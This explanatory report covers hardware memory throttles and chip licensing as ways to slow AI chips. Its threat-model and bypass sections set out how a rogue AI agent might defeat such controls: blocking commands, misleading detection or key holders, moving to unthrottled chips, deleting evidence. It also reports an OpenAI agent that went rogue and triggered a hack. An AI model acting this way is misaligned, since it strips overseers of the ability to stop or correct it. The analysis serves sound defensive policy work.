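A program cannot move more data through a closed port or a rate limiter than the circuit allows, but it can be rewritten to need less. How much this helps depends on the throttle.

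Larger tiles bring only a modest gain under the L2 response limiter. A tile of 128 by 128 results allows 64 operations for each byte that a core reads from the L2. A tile of 256 by 128 allows 85, which reduces the traffic by a quarter. Tiles of 256 by 256 would halve the traffic, but they are impractical because their running totals would fill all 256 KB of an A100 core's registers. If only the L2's replies limit the throttled prefill kernel, the 256 by 128 tile would make it a third faster. This would raise its speed from 34% of normal to about 45%, so the throttle would still be effective.

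The cache throttle looks more vulnerable. An A100 works on 108 tiles at a time, one per core. If those tiles form a block of about 10 rows and 11 columns, they share 21 strips of input data, each about 1 MB. If the cores also move along the strips together, the chip fetches each strip from DRAM only once per block. The whole prefill multiplication would then read about 0.6 GB from DRAM, compared with 6.4 GB if every tile fetched its own data. At 2 TB a second, reading 0.6 GB takes 0.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 1.3 milliseconds.

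The cache would need to hold only the parts of the strips in use at that moment. With two of its 16 ways open, it can hold 5 MB, enough for nearly a quarter of every strip, so the cores could get somewhat out of step without losing the benefit. In theory, a kernel that processed its tiles in this order might lose little speed with an eighth of the cache.

The simulated kernel lost 80%. Perhaps it took the tiles in a less favorable order, or its cores fell too far out of step. It uses a method called Stream-K, which can start cores at different points along the strips and so make sharing harder. The simulated cache may also have lost data for reasons this estimate leaves out, such as strips competing for the same sets. Simulating several tile orders with the smaller cache would settle the question, and both the simulator and the kernel library are public. Until someone does that, the 80% loss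 is best read as the effect on existing software.

Requesting data further ahead can offset the L2 latency throttle, as long as the hardware can track enough requests. That leaves the two bandwidth throttles as the best candidates for a limit that still works after retuning, although they slowed prefill less than the cache throttle did and had little effect on decode.

Some improvements help a throttled chip and a normal one equally. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the data that decode must read by up to three quarters, which could offset a cut in DRAM bandwidth to a quarter of normal. But an unthrottled chip would speed up by the same factor, so the throttled one would still be four times slower. An operator who wants to slow an AI system compared with its usual speed can ignore such gains if the system already uses them. They matter to a government that wants to keep a chip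 below a fixed level of performance, because each one raises what a capped chip can do.

### More chips, larger batches and smaller models

A limit on each chip's speed does not stop companies from buying more chips. According to IFP, three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, by April 2025. On paper, these match about 194,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 1.55 million H100s in memory bandwidth. A separate US rule restricts the use of such chips in supercomputers. IFP calculated that the buyers would have to spread the order over some 500 data centers to comply, and thought they were unlikely to do so. It also thought that one buyer, Tencent, was likely to have a cluster above the limit already. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which examines Tencent's use of H20s, concludes that controls aimed at hardware are futile. The November 2026 rule is meant to address the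 number of chips by adding up the TPP of a whole data center and any others linked to it.

Extra chips help less against a dynamic limit. A company has months to order more hardware when an export rule changes, but an AI agent whose chips suddenly slow to a fifth of their speed would have to find five times as many elsewhere. Even then, the added chips would mainly let it run more copies of a model at once. Speeding up a single copy requires dividing each layer among more chips, which then spend more time exchanging results.

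Larger batches, which weaken the L2 latency throttle, have a similar drawback. An operator serving many users could process their conversations together and recover much of the total output, but each answer would still arrive slowly. Memory capacity also limits batch size. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the caches for 1,024 conversations of about 4,000 tokens each would fill 17 A100s.

Switching to a smaller model is the simplest way to recover speed. For each token, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reads just over a ninth as much data as the 70-billion-parameter version, which would slightly more than make up for cutting DRAM bandwidth to an eighth. Ma and Forzani count this as a success because the system has become less capable. Whether it has also become less dangerous depends on the task. A smaller model may fail at a long and difficult attack on a network but still be able to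 send thousands of fraudulent messages.

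## Who can switch a throttle on, and what security risks does it add?

Anyone who can produce a valid command can control a memory throttle. Ma and Forzani designed the circuits that carry out the command, but did not settle who should send it, on what evidence, or by what route. Earlier proposals for licenses and off-switches in AI chips offer several answers. They also suggest that the keys and messages that control a throttle would be easier to attack than the throttle itself.

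### The Princeton threat model

In the Princeton study's threat model, the attacker may be an AI agent, a malicious person, or both. The agent can run code, rewrite its own kernels and interact with the operating system. The person may also have physical access to the chip, but neither attacker can alter its circuits.

This model covers two different situations. In one, a company wants to slow an AI agent that has taken over its servers. The company owns the chips, guards the building and wants the throttle to work. In the other, a government wants to slow chips whose owner it suspects, perhaps of smuggling them. That owner may have months alone with the chips, so the assumption that nobody can alter them is much harder to defend.

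Ma and Forzani treat the detection of dangerous behavior as a separate problem and mention two possible approaches. A circuit on the chip could classify the model's behavior and trigger the throttle without an outside message. This would need advances in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean, and probably a protected way to update the classifier as models change. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a command, which the chip would check cryptographically. Ma and Forzani do not say who that authority should be or how the command would get from a network to the throttle.

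Other proposals name several parties who could hold this control. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank CNAS, suggests that the manufacturer or a regulator could issue operating licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security processor whose rules could come from the chip's owner, a group of states voting together, or anyone in between. A company that only wants to restrain its own AI agents could keep the key itself, on a device the agents cannot access.

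### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, a chip needs regular permission to keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that could run in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each license is a small file containing a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a secret private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.

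The process has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its protected memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license is for this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the license passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

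Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run an A100 for about eight days. Petrie would have a regulator decide whether to grant licenses, because a manufacturer might approve customers to avoid bad publicity.

A chip in this design does no work without a license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2024 report by the research institute RAND that describes a milder version, in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. RAND compared this version to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that unlocks processor features when the customer pays for them.

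### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check from firmware into the chip's circuits and including thousands of copies of it. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

To get permission, a block generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use, and sends it to the authorizer. The authorizer sends back a signed license for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which shrinks with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's results become faulty.

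Nonces prevent anyone from reusing an old license, because each request contains a different number. A throttle would need the same protection for commands that restore full speed. Otherwise, an agent that recorded one could send it again the next time someone slowed the chip.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control.

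Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

### Where a memory throttle fits

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide licensing systems into three parts: a license, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that limits the chip when it has no valid license. They note that this action could restrict only memory transfers, so a memory throttle is one way to build it.

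| Part | Offline licensing | Embedded off-switches | Princeton throttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Signed file for one chip | Signed reply to each block's nonce | None, but an outside command needs a cryptographic check |
| Meter | Clock cycles | Operations, counted in each block | None |
| Throttling action | Chip stops, or drops to 1% in RAND's version | Blocks stop essential logic | Less cache, less bandwidth or more delay |

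RAND's 1% of normal speed is far below the roughly 20% that the strongest Princeton throttle left. The L2 response limiter could go further. It left prefill at 34% of normal speed when each bank sent one reply every eight cycles. If replies were the only remaining bottleneck, one every 270 cycles or so would reduce that to 1%. The counters would need nine bits instead of three, which adds 240 flip-flops across the chip. But the whole L2 could then deliver only about 7 GB a second, and most other programs on the chip would nearly stop too.

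### When communication stops

A throttle that waits for a command and a license that needs renewal fail in opposite ways.

| Event | Throttle needs a command to come on | Full speed needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Communication stops | The chip keeps running at full speed | The chip slows when its license runs out |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can slow chips or restore their speed | The thief can keep chips at full speed |
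| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can change the setting | Every chip slows and stays slow |

Petrie chose licenses for the embedded off-switches because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. An AI agent that controlled the network around a chip could also block the signal.

A drawback of licensing is that an accidental outage has the same effect as a refusal to renew. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices as a backup. Owners might also stockpile licenses to keep operating after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. The regulator could counter this by requiring proof that a chip had used its earlier licenses before it could receive more.

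The length of a license determines how long a chip can run after its owner or an agent cuts it off. An eight-day license may be acceptable for a smuggled chip, but an agent attacking a network could finish in hours. A one-hour license would shorten that time, but any outage longer than an hour would affect every chip.

A memory throttle makes short licenses less disruptive, because an expired license would only slow the chip. Since the throttle has several levels, an operator could impose a mild slowdown after an hour without renewal and a severe one after a day. The operator could also keep a direct throttle command for emergencies. If an attacker blocked that command, the chip would still slow eventually because its license would expire.

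### Can an attacker bypass it?

Ma and Forzani call their throttles "non-bypassable" because no software can reach them. This claim is reasonable for the throttle circuits alone, although better software might recover some of the lost speed.

Something must still set the throttle's level. If the command comes from outside, a circuit has to receive it, check it and apply it. In many data centers, the command would probably pass through networks and host computers that a capable agent might control. If the circuit checks commands reliably, the agent could not forge one, but it could block one. It might also mislead the detection system, or persuade the person holding the key that the alarm was false. An agent that could move to chips without throttles would not need to interfere with the command.

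A separate management network that the agent's servers could not reach would make blocking harder. Licenses remove most of the benefit of blocking, because the chip slows down without them. Neither measure helps if the authority fails to notice the danger and keeps issuing licenses.

Ma and Forzani therefore assume a secure trigger without demonstrating one. They measured how much the throttles slow a program, but did not test the throttles with a complete trigger or ask anyone to try to defeat the combination.

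### Stolen keys

An attacker who stole a signing key could issue valid commands without physical access to any chip. Petrie's main defense is to require signatures from several independent parties, so that one stolen key is not enough. The parties could keep their keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Manufacturers could also use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

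Collecting several signatures also takes time, which matters when an agent is already causing harm. One solution would be to let a single party order a mild, temporary slowdown but require several to extend it. Ansari found no prototype of a similar scheme for sharing control over AI training runs.

Replacing a stolen key could be difficult. The embedded off-switches have their public keys wired permanently into the chip. This prevents tampering, but a stolen private key would keep working for the life of the chip. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update could replace it. But anyone who stole the manufacturer's firmware key could also install a different public key.

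Keys stored inside computers are also at risk. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors by inspecting the data traveling to and from memory. Some of the machines were fully updated and had trusted status. With these keys, the researchers could run AI programs without the protections that NVIDIA's confidential computing is supposed to guarantee. Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this type.

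A regulator may want proof that a distant chip has slowed down. TEE.fail could let an attacker fake that proof, because it steals the type of keys that machines use to prove their condition to outsiders. It would not let the attacker forge a throttle command, because the chip needs only a public key to check one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) points out that some of the protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area in the host computer's processor, so a weakness there can also affect the GPU. An operator who can see the model's output can check for a slowdown more simply, by measuring how quickly the tokens arrive.

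### False triggers

A throttle could come on by mistake, or because someone wanted to harm its user. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a central authority with power over AI chips would attract attackers even if it never abused that power. A government might also use the throttle against a foreign rival.

A false throttle does less damage than a false shutdown, but it can still be serious. Suppose a hospital's AI service normally uses 60% of its chips' capacity. If the chips dropped to a fifth of their speed, the service could handle only a third of its usual requests. The hospital might be able to put urgent cases first, which it could not do if the chips were off.

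Accidental triggers would have to be extremely rare because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, even a low rate of false alerts causes trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had one false trigger every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day. A training run that used all the chips in step would slow down each time, because the other chips would have to wait for the throttled one.

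If each command were addressed to a particular chip and included that chip's nonce, nobody could copy a valid command to thousands of others. Commands could also expire automatically, so that a mistake would not last indefinitely. These measures protect against forged and misdirected commands, but not against an authority that signs a harmful one. The proposals rely on shared control to guard against that, but Ansari reports that nobody has worked out in detail how to share control of remote shutdown.

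### A single point of failure

Ma and Forzani list a "single point of failure" among the drawbacks of shutting down a whole chip. The phrase can mean that one faulty part stops a chip that should be running or leaves a chip running when it should stop.

A memory throttle makes accidental activation less harmful because the chip keeps running at reduced speed. It does not automatically help when the throttle fails to activate. Each of the 40 L2 banks has its own throttle circuits, but the design does not give each bank its own command checker. If one checker and one level selector control all the banks, a fault in either could leave every bank at full speed.

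Petrie's embedded off-switch shuts down the whole chip, but it has no single switch to defeat because thousands of blocks check their licenses separately. The number of independent switches a designer chooses therefore doesn't depend on how much they reduce the chip's performance.

A manufacturer could combine the two ideas by giving each L2 bank its own security block. Forty blocks would need about 1.6 million transistors, or 0.002% of the number in an H100. They would still be several times larger than the throttle they protect, the response limiter, whose 10,400 flip-flops need about 250,000 transistors at roughly two dozen each.

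This arrangement would be hard to defeat because most programs spread their data across all the banks and have to wait for the slowest one. If an attacker freed 20 banks from the response limiter, the other 20 would still deliver their share of the data at the capped rate, so the program would hardly speed up.

For the same reason, a false trigger in one bank could slow a program almost as much as false triggers in all 40. The chip could require several blocks to agree before slowing any bank, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat. Designers would have to decide whether false triggers or missed ones matter more.

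### Faulty firmware

The throttles need no firmware, but the system that delivers commands to them might. Petrie suggests that a small processor on the chip could collect the nonces and distribute the licenses. If its firmware failed, licenses might not arrive even if every security block worked correctly.

Chips already have defenses against altered firmware. Secure boot blocks firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection records the oldest version the chip may still run, so that nobody can reinstall an earlier one with a known flaw. NVIDIA's documentation, as Petrie quotes it, lists both for the H100.

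These defenses do not stop owners from continuing to run a version that the manufacturer signed before noticing a flaw. To force updates, Petrie and colleagues would have the security processor block the chip if it missed a regular update, for example every three months. But this gives the people who sign updates as much power as those who sign commands. One bad update could disable throttles, or switch them on, in every chip that installed it. Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect the design, which would help outsiders find mistakes before they spread.

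Flaws in the circuits are harder to fix because an update cannot change a chip's wiring. Petrie acknowledges that faulty security blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the testing that manufacturers already do on other circuits to reduce the risk.

### Physical tampering

The Princeton threat model excludes changes to the chip, so the study offers no defense against them. This gap matters more for a government trying to control chips in someone else's building than for a company slowing its own agent, because only the company can rely largely on locked doors and trusted staff.

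Ansari divides attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing security features can address. Well-funded criminal groups could interfere with a chip's power supply to cause errors during a license check. States with specialist laboratories could alter individual circuits, but doing so on thousands of chips would be too slow and expensive. Ansari is more concerned that a state could insert a hidden flaw into every chip during design or manufacturing.

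Petrie proposes resisting physical attacks by repeating the security circuits across the chip. An attacker would have to alter thousands of separate blocks, each with its security circuits right next to logic that the chip needs. The blocks could also include detectors for electrical interference and run their checks at random times.

Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for such defenses, and Petrie's figures support the objection. The circuit that checks signatures needs almost 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors, which leaves only about 4,000 for everything else. But 40,000 is not a hard limit, since 10,000 blocks of twice that size would still take up only about 1% of an H100.

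Another option is to seal the chip in an enclosure that erases its keys or disables it when someone breaks in. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on such enclosures covers smart cards and other low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so their enclosures must also let out a great deal of heat. An enclosure could also destroy an expensive chip by mistake. Petrie and colleagues would keep the break-in detector completely separate from the processor that receives messages, so that nobody could set it off remotely.

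In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chipmakers could develop adequate security for on-chip controls in 18 months to four years. It suggested starting with chips on which tampering would leave visible signs, backed by occasional inspections. Inspectors could check a random sample. If 1% of chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding a flaw introduced at the factory is a different problem, because every chip in the sample might have it. Petrie proposes taking some chips apart and comparing them with the approved design, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are getting harder to spot as chips become more complex.

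### Leaks through timing and messages

Programs that share a cache can spy on one another through timing, because a request takes longer when another program has pushed the data out. A throttle could make this easier. With all 16 ways open, a program has to load many blocks into a set before it displaces everything there, but with only two open, any two new blocks will displace the other new data in that set. Ma and Forzani did not measure whether this would leak more information in practice.

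*Camouflage* hides such patterns with fake traffic, which the Princeton limiter lacks. An operator could instead give each program its own cache banks, as NVIDIA's MIG does, or avoid sharing a throttled chip between customers who do not trust each other.

An AI agent that notices the throttle cannot remove it but might respond by deleting evidence or moving to other machines. A large slowdown, such as a fivefold one, would be hard to disguise because the agent could notice it without precise measurement. It would be safest to save the logs and restrict the agent's network access before switching the throttle on.

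The messages that control a throttle could also leak information. Petrie estimates that the embedded off-switches would have to send about 10 KB of nonces for each round of licenses, which could be a concern for data centers that deliberately have no outside connection. Nonces are random numbers, so encrypted stolen data would look much like them. The estimate seems low for a chip with thousands of blocks. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 KB is enough for about 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 KB. A throttle with one block for each L2 bank would need only 640 bytes.

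A throttle can slow a chip without revealing what the chip is calculating, but whoever decides when to use it needs some evidence of what the AI system is doing. A government that collected this evidence might see trade secrets and private conversations. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s as a way to let its agencies listen to encrypted phone calls. Privacy objections and technical flaws kept it from being widely adopted.

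## Are chipmakers or governments likely to adopt memory throttles?

Neither of the two US bills closest to the subject would require a memory throttle, and a law that did would take years to have much effect. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models but let them choose how. The Chip Security Act is about where exported chips end up. The chip industry and China have objected even to that bill, which is milder than a throttle mandate, so a throttle that a government could control remotely would probably meet more objections. A company that wants to slow its own AI agents would face fewer obstacles.

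### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced this bill on July 23, 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that one of its agents went rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that operate a very expensive AI system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would place no duties on chipmakers and does not specify any hardware. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down.

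Throttling is among the milder measures that the department must consider requiring, but it is not on that mandatory list. It covers limits on the model's speed, its users' access and the computing power it receives. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the ability to throttle as a requirement, which goes further than the July draft.

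A company could do all of this in software, for example by limiting how many tokens each user receives or by giving the model fewer chips. A memory throttle would also slow the model, but nobody could design and manufacture one in 90 days. The department would have to reissue its rule every year, so it might require hardware throttles in a later version if suitable chips existed by then.

A hardware throttle would add the most to software limits when the operator has lost control. An agent that had taken over the scheduling software could restore its own access to the withheld chips, and a thief running a stolen copy of a model would have no reason to slow it down. The bill does little about the thief, who is unlikely to earn the $500 million from the model needed for the bill to apply.

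Lieu argues that the government currently has no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. Ma and Forzani make much the same argument for throttles. The bill's appeal process strengthens the case for throttles. A company could contest an order within 48 hours, and the department would then have five days to respond, but the order would stay in force. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company had an answer, and a slowdown would do less damage in that time than a shutdown.

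Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is weak evidence of support for throttles built into chips, because the question did not cover them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, the chairman, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs to know they will not reach the Chinese military.

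The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the text would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists the act as one of three chip measures in the text. The other two restrict exports of chips and of the machines that make them.

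The version of the Chip Security Act that the committee approved in March would require every covered chip sent abroad to have, within a year, a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted the chip illegally (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so regular inspections of the buyer's data center might be enough.

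The strictest option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

A memory throttle could slow a chip that fails a location check, though it cannot show where the chip is. Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify. Slowing the chip instead would be a milder penalty.

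The March version leaves some room for such additions. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require them, but it could decide to require none. If the bill became law in December 2026, the last deadline would fall in December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, considers that far too slow.

Researchers disagree more about how much tracking chips would achieve than about whether it is possible. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks are affordable and would produce useful leads on smugglers, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government mandates one. The case for a trial period is stronger for memory throttles, because nobody has yet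 tested one in a real GPU.

### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

NVIDIA's engineers may be more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private, NVIDIA's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. The remark was also about tracking, so it does not show that NVIDIA thinks a secure throttle is feasible.

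NVIDIA wrote in an August 2025 blog post that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. It argued that a control built into the hardware would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, and contrasted this with optional software that the chip's owner controls. A throttle whose key belonged to the owner would avoid part of this objection. But the Princeton design deliberately puts the throttle where software cannot reach it, so it would still be a built-in control of the kind NVIDIA warned about.

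The post came after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained any backdoor. If a later chip did contain a throttle that the US government could operate, Chinese buyers would have good reason to choose a domestic chip instead.

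China now objects to the bills themselves. Chow (2026) reported the government's reaction in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* in July 2026, when Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defense bill. Ansari expects many other chip-importing countries to resist, because remote control would give the few countries that produce chips power over everyone else's computers.

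The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as first introduced, suggests that better chip security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. By the same logic, a government might approve the sale of a faster chip if it could slow that chip later. Chipmakers would then sell more, provided that foreign customers accepted this condition.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that comes closer to throttling. It would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A memory throttle could enforce such a license.

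### Fixed Set: limiting clusters instead of chips

The main alternative in hardware policy is to restrict the links between chips. Under a RAND proposal called Fixed Set, a chip could exchange data quickly with a pod, a group of chips approved in advance, but only slowly with any other chip. Ansari also describes a related idea, which grew out of a US government request for comments, to limit connections outside the pod to less than 1 GB a second.

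| Use | Fixed Set | Memory throttle |
|---|---|---|
| A small model on one chip | No effect | Slower |
| A larger model within one pod | No effect | Slower |
| Training across many pods | Much slower with ordinary methods | Probably slower, but not simulated |
| When the limit applies | All the time | After a command |

Fixed Set targets the training of very large models, which needs thousands of chips working together. Suppose several pods train copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and must combine their results. A full set of 16-bit updates is 140 GB, which takes 140 seconds to send at 1 GB a second. Ordinary training repeats this exchange after every step, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

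Newer training methods exchange data far less often. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1, which were spread across several countries, synchronized once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 140-second transfer would take only about 6% of the time. Ansari notes that startups have used such methods for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and that it is unclear whether they can keep up with the largest models. If the methods can, Fixed Set will lose much of its value.

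A memory throttle is mainly meant to slow an AI agent that already runs inside a pod, which Fixed Set would not do. But a throttle that stays off until an emergency would not prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in the meantime. A government worried about both problems would need both measures, or a memory throttle that it switched on during unapproved training.

### Which measures need new chips?

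Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" measures already exist as products or working prototypes. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Memory throttles are not among the 20, so the last row of the table is inferred from Ansari's definitions.

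| Measure | Ansari's rating | Could it cover chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies cutting off customers | Currently deployable | Yes |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Yes, on chips such as the H100 |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Partly, if firmware can enforce it |
| Off-switches built into circuits | Requires R&D | No |
| Limits on links, built into chips | Speculative | No |
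| Princeton memory throttles | Requires R&D (inferred) | No |

Memory throttles may be closer to deployment than the off-switches in the same category. Intel and NVIDIA already sell chips that can partition their caches, and Wentzlaff's group included a bandwidth limiter in a 25-core processor it had manufactured. The secure trigger needed to activate a throttle is less mature, and a throttle is of little use for safety without one.

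Static memory limits are among the easier options to deploy, since NVIDIA already sells cards with reduced bandwidth. A government that only wants to cap the speed of exported chips can use static limits today, so it has less reason to demand dynamic ones.

Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume immature mechanisms already exist, because nobody could enforce such laws. A government following this advice would fund a prototype memory throttle and an independent attempt to break it before deciding whether to mandate throttles.

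Ansari considers measures that change the hardware effectively unavailable unless the law requires them. The cache controls that Intel and NVIDIA sell are a partial counterexample, because both companies added them voluntarily to help customers share a machine. A chipmaker might add a memory throttle for the same reason, but those customers would want to control it from software, and a safety throttle can't allow that.

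### Lead times and the chips already in use

A chipmaker has to include a throttle while designing the chip. NVIDIA's Rubin is already in mass production, so the first NVIDIA chip that could have one would be a successor to Rubin.

CNAS estimates that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The throttle circuits are small and might take less time to develop, but the trigger needs the same security as the other controls.

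Governments could lose their influence because of this delay. They can impose a feature on most of the world's AI chips only while a few companies in a few countries make those chips. Ansari expects that concentration to last until sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

Meanwhile, chips without throttles keep accumulating, and a new law could not add throttling circuits to those already shipped. At 1,000 racks a month, NVIDIA would ship about 1.3 million more Rubin GPUs in 18 months and 3.5 million in four years.

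How much these older chips matter depends on how fast production grows. Suppose every new chip has a throttle from a certain date. If the world's total computing power doubles each year and no old chips are retired, the older ones will provide half of it after one year and about 6% after four. If production stays constant instead, and the older chips equal four years of output, they will still provide half of the total after four years.

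Even 6% could be enough for a smuggler or an escaped agent, since one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. A government that relied on throttles would have to track the older chips for years, which is one reason to start with location checks.

A company restraining its own agents has an easier task, because it only has to control the machines those agents can reach. It could buy throttled chips for its most capable agents and block their access to other machines, without waiting for the rest of the world to replace its hardware. Until such chips are on sale, it can lower the clock speed of its existing GPUs or give the agents fewer of them, as long as the agents cannot reach the software that controls these limits.
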